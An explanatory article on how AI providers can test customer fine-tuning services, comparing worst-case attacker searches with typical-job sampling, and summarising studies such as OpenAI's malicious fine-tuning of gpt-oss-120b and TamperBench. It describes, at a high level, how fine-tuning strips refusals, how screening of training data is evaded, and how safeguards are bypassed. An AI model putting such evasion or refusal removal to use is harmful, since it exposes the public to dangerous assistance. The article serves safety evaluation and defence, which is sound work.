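# Worst-case and typical-job testing of customer fine-tuning by AI model providers

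## What can customers change through a hosted fine-tuning service, and what are the two ways to test it?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers it consists of, so that its output moves closer to what the trainer wants. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer sends data, the provider uses its own computers to train its model (the base model) on that data, and the customer then sends requests to the new version. The provider keeps the weights throughout.

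Most customer fine-tuning is ordinary commercial work. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) lists common uses such as writing better code in a particular programming language and summarising text in a set format. The job site Indeed trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations, which let it shorten its prompts by 80% and go from under one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service.

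A provider tests its base model for safety, but a customer's training then changes that model. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts, and Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Training on ten harmful examples made both models respond to most harmful prompts, and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Popular, harmless datasets also weakened the models' refusals, though by less. Both models date from 2023, so the figures will not carry over to current ones. But the experiments show why a provider might test either the most harmful model that a determined customer could produce or the models that ordinary customers do produce.

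### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer writes prompts and the answers the model should give. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, and training changes the weights to make the customer's tokens more probable. After enough examples, the model answers new prompts in the same way. Google Cloud recommends the method for tasks whose output is easy to define, such as classification and simple summaries.

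Preference tuning suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. Each training example has a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. The model learns to give the preferred answer a higher probability and the other a lower one, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains. OpenAI and Microsoft offer a form of it called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

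In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a reward function instead of sample answers. The reward function is a rule that gives any answer a numerical score. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes how the model generates answers to a prompt, the reward function scores each one, and the service updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists the scoring rules it accepts, which range from a simple text match to a score from another model or a Python program that the customer writes. Because the scoring rule contains the customer's aim, a safety check that reads only the training examples reveals less about that aim.

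Any of these methods can change all of the model's weights or train only a small add-on. Changing all the weights, called full fine-tuning, can give better results on very complex tasks, but it costs more to train and to run. The common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in W.

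Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names LoRA as the method behind the company's service. Google also trains add-ons, which it calls by the general name "adapters". Providers use add-ons because they can run one copy of the base model and attach a different small file for each customer. LoRA is not a safety limit, though, because the correction is part of the calculation of every answer, including answers to requests unrelated to the customer's task.

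### One job from upload to use

Microsoft documents the whole fine-tuning process for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. For example, a shop that wants a model to answer customer emails in the shop's style puts its past emails and good replies into a text file, one conversation per line, and uploads it. The file must have at least 10 examples and be under 512 MB.

Before training starts, software scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, as Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the shop receives a message naming the categories. Otherwise the job waits in a queue, then trains for minutes to hours. After each pass over the data, the service saves a checkpoint, which is a complete working model. The three most recent checkpoints stay available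 when the job finishes.

Microsoft then checks the finished model. A program holds simulated conversations with it and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the shop cannot put the model into use. It gets the names of the categories and pays nothing for the training run. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the service records only whether the model is deployable. The categories do not include help with computer intrusion, and the document lists only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as models under check. How well such screening works depends on what an attacker tries.

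If the model passes, the shop deploys it and pays by the hour for hosting, on top of its use.

OpenAI's service works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* shows the record of a small sample job that made ten passes over the data, used 1,700 training tokens in all, and took about 15 minutes from creation to finish. The record also includes a random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, so two runs that differ only in seed can produce different models. The data, the training settings and the seed together define a fine-tuning job.

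### Who offers it now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of those two in the first days of January will therefore get little more than a week's use from it.

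Microsoft still trains OpenAI's models for its own customers. It lists GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family for supervised training and o4-mini for reinforcement training. The same list has reinforcement training of GPT-5 in private preview, while Microsoft's news round-up for May 2026 calls it "gated GA", meaning general availability behind some form of approval. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, extended training on those two older models for the hundreds of current customers.

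Google is expanding its fine-tuning options. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a preview of reinforcement training for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 15 June 2026. According to Google Cloud, supervised training of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November, eleven weeks after the model did. The November announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon describe those models' features at length but do not mention tuning.

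The models open to general customer training at these three companies are therefore older or smaller than the best ones each company sells. This matters especially for worst-case testing, because a weaker model is harder to train up to the provider's danger threshold, the level of capability or harmful behaviour above which the provider has said it will not release a model without further safeguards.

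Stanford HAI's January 2024 list of companies that offered or planned such services also included Amazon and Anthropic. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now documents reinforcement training for tasks that take a model several turns.

Some of the same companies also sell hosted training of open-weight models, which is a different market. Microsoft offers it in preview for gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-32B and Ministral-3B, the last from the French company Mistral. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Google's own Gemma 4 family. Specialist hosts give customers more control. On Tinker, a service run by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, customers write their own training loop, including the rewards and the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service opened with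 14 models and has since added more than 20, and that its models now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters (individual weights).

What a test can establish depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Outsiders can normally train a closed model only through the hosted service, so the service's limits and checks also limit what a customer can make. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and train it without any checks, so a worst-case test of the hosted service needs to measure what hosting adds. For a trillion-parameter model, that is mainly access to enough computers.

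### Few settings, almost unlimited data

Customers of the closed-model services control only a few training settings. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and customers can raise or lower it by applying a multiplier to a standard value. The batch size is the number of examples used for each update. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises customers to leave all settings at their defaults for a first job.

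| | Settings for supervised training | Suggested amount of data | Data limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Passes over the data, learning-rate multiplier, batch size (up to 256), seed | Start with 50 examples; hundreds or thousands work best | At least 10 examples; file under 512 MB |
| Google Cloud | Passes over the data, learning-rate multiplier, adapter size | 100 to 500 examples or more | At most 10 million text examples; 1 GB file; 131,072 tokens per example |
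| OpenAI | Passes over the data, learning-rate multiplier, batch size | Start with 50 examples | At least 10 examples |

The data limits in the Google row are Google Cloud's limits for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which allows adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Other methods add a few settings. DPO at OpenAI adds a number, beta, which controls how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. For reinforcement jobs, Google also lets customers choose how many answers the model generates per prompt and how long they may be. Hosts of open-weight models tend to offer more settings. Nebius, for instance, lets customers switch LoRA on or off.

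A provider could cover the basic settings fairly well by testing every combination of a set of values. Ten values for the number of passes, ten for the learning-rate multiplier and nine for the batch size (powers of two from 1 to 256) make 900 combinations. That is a lot of training runs, but the list is finite, and neighbouring values will often give similar models.

Nothing comparable is possible for the data. If a customer chose ten examples, the smallest dataset that OpenAI and Microsoft accept, from a pool of one million conversations, they could make about 3 × 10⁵³ different datasets. Real customers write their own examples and can submit far more than ten, and in a reinforcement job they may also write the scoring program.

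Customers can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* shows how to start a new job from a tuned model or one of its checkpoints, and OpenAI and Microsoft allow the same for OpenAI's models. The permitted range, meaning all the jobs that a service's limits and checks allow, therefore includes sequences of jobs that might each look unremarkable alone.

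Some of the limits restrict customers less than they appear to. A reinforcement job on Foundry pauses when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The same is true of the ten-example minimum. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, yet ten were enough to undo refusals in the experiments that Stanford HAI describes. Both may be right if, as the Stanford brief suggests, harmful training mostly removes a model's guardrails and exposes behaviour that was already there, which would take less data than teaching a new task.

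### The two quantities

Here, *j* is one fine-tuning job and *H(j)* is the harm score of the model it produces. *H* could be a harmful-compliance score, for example the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model fulfils, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

A typical-job test concerns the jobs that customers run. Call their distribution *P*. The test estimates one of two numbers:

- the mean harm, E[*H(j)*], with *j* drawn from *P*;
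- the share of jobs above some threshold *t*, which is Pr[*H(j)* > *t*], again with *j* drawn from *P*.

The provider takes a random sample of *n* jobs, scores each finished model, and calculates either the mean score or the share of bad jobs. The choice matters because groups with the same mean can have different shares of bad jobs. For example, a hundred jobs that all score 0.05 have the same mean as 95 jobs that score 0 and five that score 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first group has no bad jobs and the second has 5%. A record of verdicts like the one Microsoft keeps would give the share of models that fail its check, but not the mean score.

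The provider also has to decide whether to count every job equally or weight each one by its use. If every job counts equally, a model that sends 20 million messages a month counts as much as one that its owner tried once and abandoned. Weighting by use gives a better estimate of how much harm reaches people, but it requires data on use as well as on training.

A worst-case test concerns the permitted range, *R*. An attacker with a given budget, skill and access, *A*, can carry out only some of the jobs in it, *R_A*. The test estimates

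max *H(j)* over all *j* in *R_A*.

Many worst-case tests add a capability requirement, under which an attack succeeds only if the model stays competent after training, because a model that agrees to everything but answers in nonsense is of little use to an attacker. These tests then take the maximum only over jobs that meet the requirement.

Nobody can try every job in *R_A*, so the provider searches among them and reports the worst model it finds. Apart from measurement error, this result can understate the worst case but not overstate it, because a better search might find a worse model. An estimate from a random sample of typical jobs can be too high or too low, and its likely error shrinks as the sample grows.

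Worst-case and typical-job testing can give very different answers. For example, a hypothetical service runs 1,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, each a copy of one of five distinct jobs.

| Job | Runs per month | Harm score *H* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer-service replies | 400 | 0.02 |
| 2. Contract summaries | 300 | 0.03 |
| 3. Code in a company's house style | 200 | 0.02 |
| 4. A role-play character | 99 | 0.15 |
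| 5. Data built to remove refusals | 1 | 0.90 |

The mean score is 0.037, 0.1% of jobs score above 0.5, and the maximum is 0.90. A provider might call the service safe based on the first two figures alone, or close it based on the maximum alone.

The two measures also improve with different fixes. If the provider halves the harm score of the role-play job by changing a default setting, the mean falls by a fifth, to 0.029, and the maximum stays at 0.90. If it instead finds a check that blocks only job 5, the maximum falls to 0.15, while the mean falls only from 0.037 to 0.036.

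If no customer has run Job 5 yet, it does not affect the typical-job figures, but the worst case is still 0.90 because the job is within the permitted range. The worst case also depends on which attacker the provider assumes. For an attacker who could not assemble the job's dataset, or could not get it past the data check, the worst case is 0.15.

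## What should a provider assume about a malicious customer?

A worst-case test is meaningful only if the provider specifies the attacker it assumes. Nuclear regulators define a "design-basis threat", the attack that a plant must withstand, and a provider of hosted fine-tuning can do something similar. Its description should also cover customers who mean no harm, because they too can end up with a harmful model. The budgets and attempt counts below are illustrative.

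| | Careless customer | Honest customer with tainted third-party data | Opportunist | Resourced expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A useful product | A useful product, though whoever planted the data wants it to misbehave | A model that stops refusing | A model that is dangerously capable and does not refuse |
| Budget | Normal business spending | Normal business spending | Under $100 | $100,000 or more |
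| Skill | Can follow the provider's guide | Same, but the planter may be an expert | Can follow published instructions | Machine-learning team plus specialists in the harmful field |
| Data | Own records or a popular public dataset | Mostly clean, with some planted examples | Small and cheap to gather | Large and built for the purpose |
| Attempts | A few | One, and the planter never sees the result | A handful, on one account | Hundreds, over many accounts |
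| What a test must include | Ordinary datasets at default settings, scored on harmful requests | The same datasets with planted examples, scored also on behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances | Published attacks, repeated with several seeds | A search over data and settings by skilled testers, including training for ability |

Typical-job testing mainly concerns careless customers. Stanford HAI reported that refusals weakened after harmless training, and this also happened with image datasets.

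Tainted data is harder to classify because the person who planted the examples does not hold the account. Closing the account would punish the victim and not the attacker. But the attacker also cannot choose the training settings or try out the finished model, so a test that lets the attacker control the whole job will overstate the risk from tainted data.

An expert can run any job that an opportunist can, so if a thorough expert search finds nothing dangerous, the provider has little need for a separate opportunist test. If the search finds something dangerous, the provider needs to know how cheaply others could get the same result, since far more people can spend $10 on misuse than $100,000.

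### Removing refusals and adding ability

Malicious fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that the model applies its existing abilities to harmful requests. It can also add dangerous abilities that the model lacked.

Removing refusals takes much less training because it mostly changes one general tendency. For example, to turn a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests into one that complies with 99%, training has to move its log-odds of refusing from about +4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) to about −4.6. The choice between refusing and answering is similar for requests about malware and requests about bombs, so a change learned on one can carry over to the other. In Stanford HAI's experiments, the tuned models answered kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data.

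Adding ability usually means improving many things at once. Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It then completes the whole attack about 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰). To reach 50%, it would have to get each step right about 96.6% of the time, which ten examples are unlikely to teach.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows the difference between adding a capability and removing safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai improved the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. On 100 tasks that required taking control of a program, the previous version scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports that removing GLM-5.3's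 safeguards cost about $1,200.

The two harms need different tests. For refusal removal, the provider can measure what its base model can do when it does not refuse. If that version is not dangerous, removing refusals alone will not make the model dangerous. For added ability, the provider has to train the model and measure how capable it becomes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind at OpenAI, which trained an open-weight model for maximum ability in biology and cybersecurity. This second test is more important for a service that offers reinforcement training than for one that offers only supervised training, because reinforcement lets a model improve at tasks for which the customer has no good answers to copy.

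For both kinds of harm, a provider should assume that the attacker wants a model that is capable as well as compliant. Suppose one training run produces a model that complies with 95% of harmful requests but now gets only 20% of difficult tasks right. Another produces a model that complies with 70% and gets 55% right. If compliance and competence are independent, the first model gives useful help on 19% of harmful requests and the second on about 39%. An attacker would choose the second model, but a provider that tests only compliance would treat the first as the worst case.

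The requirement should also be based on the skill the attacker needs. A tuned model could keep its score on a general knowledge test while losing the ability to write working code, or the reverse, so for a cyber attacker the provider should measure performance on cyber tasks.

### Attacking through the service or with the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it in any way, as often as they can afford, without anyone else seeing the attempts. A provider that hosts fine-tuning limits and checks each job, and can also log how the customer uses the model and close the account.

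*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) assumes that a malicious customer controls the dataset and training settings such as the learning rate. The provider can respond by mixing harmlessness examples into the training data, or by using a model to monitor the tuned model's inputs and outputs. The monitor can be an unmodified model, which the customer has not influenced, or the tuned model itself. The provider must also keep the service useful for honest customers, so it cannot simply block anything slightly suspicious.

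Most of these measures depend on controlling access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers cannot apply monitoring or user bans to every copy of an open-weight model, and that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Releasing weights is also permanent, whereas a hosted provider that discovers a new attack can change its checks the same day or withdraw the service.

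Closing accounts limits how many attempts an attacker gets. If the provider has a 20% chance of catching each malicious job and closes the account whenever it does, an attacker has about an 11% chance of finishing ten jobs (0.8¹⁰). This assumes that the chances are independent, which may be false if the attacker has found a dataset that the checks always miss. The attacker may also be able to open a new account, so a provider that limits the attacker to ten attempts in its test should be able to explain what would prevent further attempts in practice.

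Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones. Its experiments supported this for attacks that remove refusals. The argument is weaker for attacks that need hundreds of attempts or a long training run, because the provider has more chances to notice them.

The hosted attacker may get a stronger model in exchange for these limits, since the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones. Whether it is stronger depends on which models the provider lets customers fine-tune.

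### Should tests run with screening on or off?

Screening means the provider's checks on training data, finished models and how those models are used. A worst-case test with screening off shows what customers could make if every check failed, while a test with screening on shows what the testers managed to get through the current service.

Testing models with their safeguards off has a precedent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared an open-weight Chinese model with closed American ones. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the closed models with system-level safeguards off to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum ability, although the public versions have those safeguards on. The tests did not involve customer fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies to it.

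A result with screening off also lasts longer, because it still holds if the provider replaces its data filter or an attacker learns to evade the filter. A result with screening on depends on how good the testers were at getting past the checks, and a new evasion method can overturn it. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, showed that attackers can defeat screening that judges training examples individually.

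But a provider that tests only with screening off may reject a service that is safe in practice. It also learns nothing about whether its checks work. Running both tests gives more information:

- If the model stays below the danger threshold with screening off, the service does not depend on screening to prevent that harm. The main remaining doubt is whether the testers searched well enough.
- If the model crosses the threshold only with screening off, the safety of the service rests on its checks. The provider then needs to have skilled people attack those checks, and to repeat the exercise when the checks or known attacks change.
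- If it crosses the threshold with screening on, customers can already make a dangerous model.

A fourth result, dangerous with screening on but safe with it off, should not happen. Screening can only remove jobs from the permitted range, so the true maximum with screening on cannot be higher. If testers do get this result, they probably searched less thoroughly with screening off.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A provider applying this rule to customers' tuned models could use a test with screening off to find out whether they reach the threshold, and one with screening on to judge whether its safeguards are enough.

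The testers should also record where screening stopped each job. A check on the data prevents the harmful model from being made, while a later check may catch it only after training or after some use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), for instance, describes an AI agent that examines the dataset, the original model and the tuned model, and gives the job a risk level. A test that ends when training finishes will count a job as a success for the attacker even if such an agent would have caught it.

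Typical-job tests should normally run with screening on, because they are meant to describe the models that customers actually receive.

### Would attackers simply use open-weight models?

One objection to worst-case testing of a hosted service is that a serious attacker would not use the service. They could download an open-weight model and remove its refusals in private, with no risk of losing an account. If so, restricting the service would inconvenience honest customers and stop very little harm.

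There is good evidence that open-weight models are already enough for some serious misuse. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker might not need to fine-tune the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic.

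Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Cost alone would therefore not lead an attacker to choose a closed model.

The objection is weaker when the attacker needs the best model available. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the task:

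- On general ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.
- On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.
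- *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer than they are.

Models' abilities can jump within a few months. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3, which came out the next month, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, managed 56. If the two sets of tests are comparable, GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview but was still far behind the strongest closed models of July.

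All of these estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. A provider deciding about fine-tuning needs to compare open-weight models with the ones its customers can train. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The OpenAI models that customers can train, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, are all older than GPT-5.2. An attacker looking for raw ability would probably do better with GLM-5.2 than with any of them.

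OpenAI's service has become even less attractive for making a model more capable. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement training there, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as its shutdown date. The case is less clear at Google, because Gemini 3.8 Flash dates from September 2026 and is recent enough that a tuned version might beat the open-weight alternatives at some tasks.

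The provider can put the comparison into its test by giving the same attacker an open-weight model. If *H*_open is the highest harm score that the attacker reaches with it, the service adds

max *H(j)* − *H*_open, with *j* in *R_A*,

or nothing if this is negative. The choice of harm score matters a great deal here. An open-weight model with its refusals removed may comply with almost every request, so *H*_open on a pure compliance score will be close to 1 and no hosted model can add much. A score that also measures competence will show the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

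The comparison also goes out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026, Kimi K3 did better in July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so a provider would need a separate comparison for biological weapons or any other kind of harm.

Even a temporary lead can justify restrictions. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar models without the same safeguards. A provider that let customers train away the safeguards on its newest model would shorten that time.

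The objection also does not account for customers who mean no harm. If a company's support chatbot stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, or someone else has tampered with its training data, the company will expose its users to the result no matter what models attackers can download. Good open-weight alternatives justify spending less on testing for expert attackers, but not on testing ordinary jobs.

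### How often customers attempt misuse

The published figures on the size of these services do not measure how often customers attempt misuse. OpenAI's count of tuned models covers every purpose, as does davevoutila's figure for Microsoft, whose customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by February 2026. Experiments like Stanford HAI's show that an attack is possible, but not how many customers try it.

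A provider's count of blocked jobs would help it estimate how many jobs are malicious, but the count could be far from the true number. Suppose customers submit 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and screening blocks 8 of the malicious jobs and 1% of the honest ones. The provider would record about 1,008 blocked jobs, over 99% of them honest, and the count would not include the two malicious jobs that got through. To estimate the true rate of malicious jobs, the provider would have to investigate a sample of the blocked jobs and a sample of the jobs it let through. The second sample would need to be very large to contain even one malicious job.

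## What have worst-case fine-tuning tests found?

Most published worst-case tests of fine-tuning use open-weight models. Their results show what attackers can do when they have the weights, so they apply only in part to customers of a hosted service.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of how it will behave after an attacker retrains it.

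The team assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, but could do a lot of further training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, about a quarter of that total.

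The attack had two stages. The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team then trained a biology version on specialist data with a web browser, and a cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system or a piece of code to find a hidden string.

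OpenAI compared the attacked model with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the attacked model scored below o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below the threshold too. OpenAI also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

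| Test | Attacked model against o3 | Against the open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three | Above the experts' 20% or so |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
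| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for unpublished procedures | Worse | Better than all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Three points worse | Not compared | No baseline |
| Five simulated networks to break into | Both 0% | Not compared | No baseline |

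SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the attacked model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio rated the model below o3 for reliability and depth in a wider assessment that included manual attempts to draw out harmful help.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so the first stage, which removed refusals, could not help, and any change from the second stage was too small to distinguish from noise. The model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to the broad training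 that gpt-oss had already received in using tools over many steps. They also tried supervised training and several ways of giving the model more attempts or more choices per step, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code on their own machine, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

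OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open-weight models is better supported than the judgement of its absolute risk. OpenAI did not maliciously train the rival models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. A fairer comparison would have made gpt-oss look less important. But its absolute risk may be understated, because a better-prepared attacker might have got further than OpenAI did. The team listed several weaknesses in its attack: small training sets that covered only some of the relevant skills, simple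 tools, and no attempt to put back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on comparisons alone, since a series of releases could each add a little risk and together carry open-weight models past the danger threshold.

The scores are now out of date. In August 2025, no model in the study could break into any of the five simulated networks unaided. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, a level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. Gpt-oss passed its test largely because the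 underlying model was not capable enough to be dangerous, and a provider cannot assume that about a model from 2026.

### What outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI reported acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 most urgent.

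After METR asked for checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced a version of it that overestimated performance and retested all the models. It also added training data on finding errors in lab procedures, as METR had suggested. ProtocolQA mattered most of the four biology tests because it was the only one on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. If the attacked model had beaten the experts there too, it would have been harder to argue that the model was below High.

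OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This limit is understandable before a launch, but it excludes slow work such as commissioning a large set of expert-written training data. Wallace and colleagues listed small training sets as one weakness of their work, so the deadline probably made the attack weaker than the assumed attacker could have managed. METR also had no mandate to consider richer attackers, or a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for honest reasons and then publishes the result. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

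METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning ones set before the test, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore examine how OpenAI produced its worst-case result, but not the threshold it compared that result with.

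The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

### TamperBench: searching for the worst settings

OpenAI studied one model in depth. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead ran nine cheaper attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Six of the attacks train the model on harmful data in different ways, two train it on harmless data, and one leaves the weights unchanged and manipulates the model's internal representation of a prompt.

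The harmful-compliance score was StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For the capability requirement, the team used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each training attack on each model, they ran 40 trials with different settings. Search software chose the settings, using earlier results to decide what to try next. If *H(k)* is the harm score from trial *k*, *C(k)* is the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro after that trial, and *C₀* is its accuracy before the attack, the reported result is

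max *H(k)* over *k* = 1, …, 40, with *C(k)* ≥ 0.9 *C₀*.

The team therefore discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original accuracy. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference. The most effective kind averaged 0.84 across the models, and the least effective of the six that train on harmful data averaged 0.76. A provider that blocked only the most effective attack would gain little, because an attacker could switch to another.

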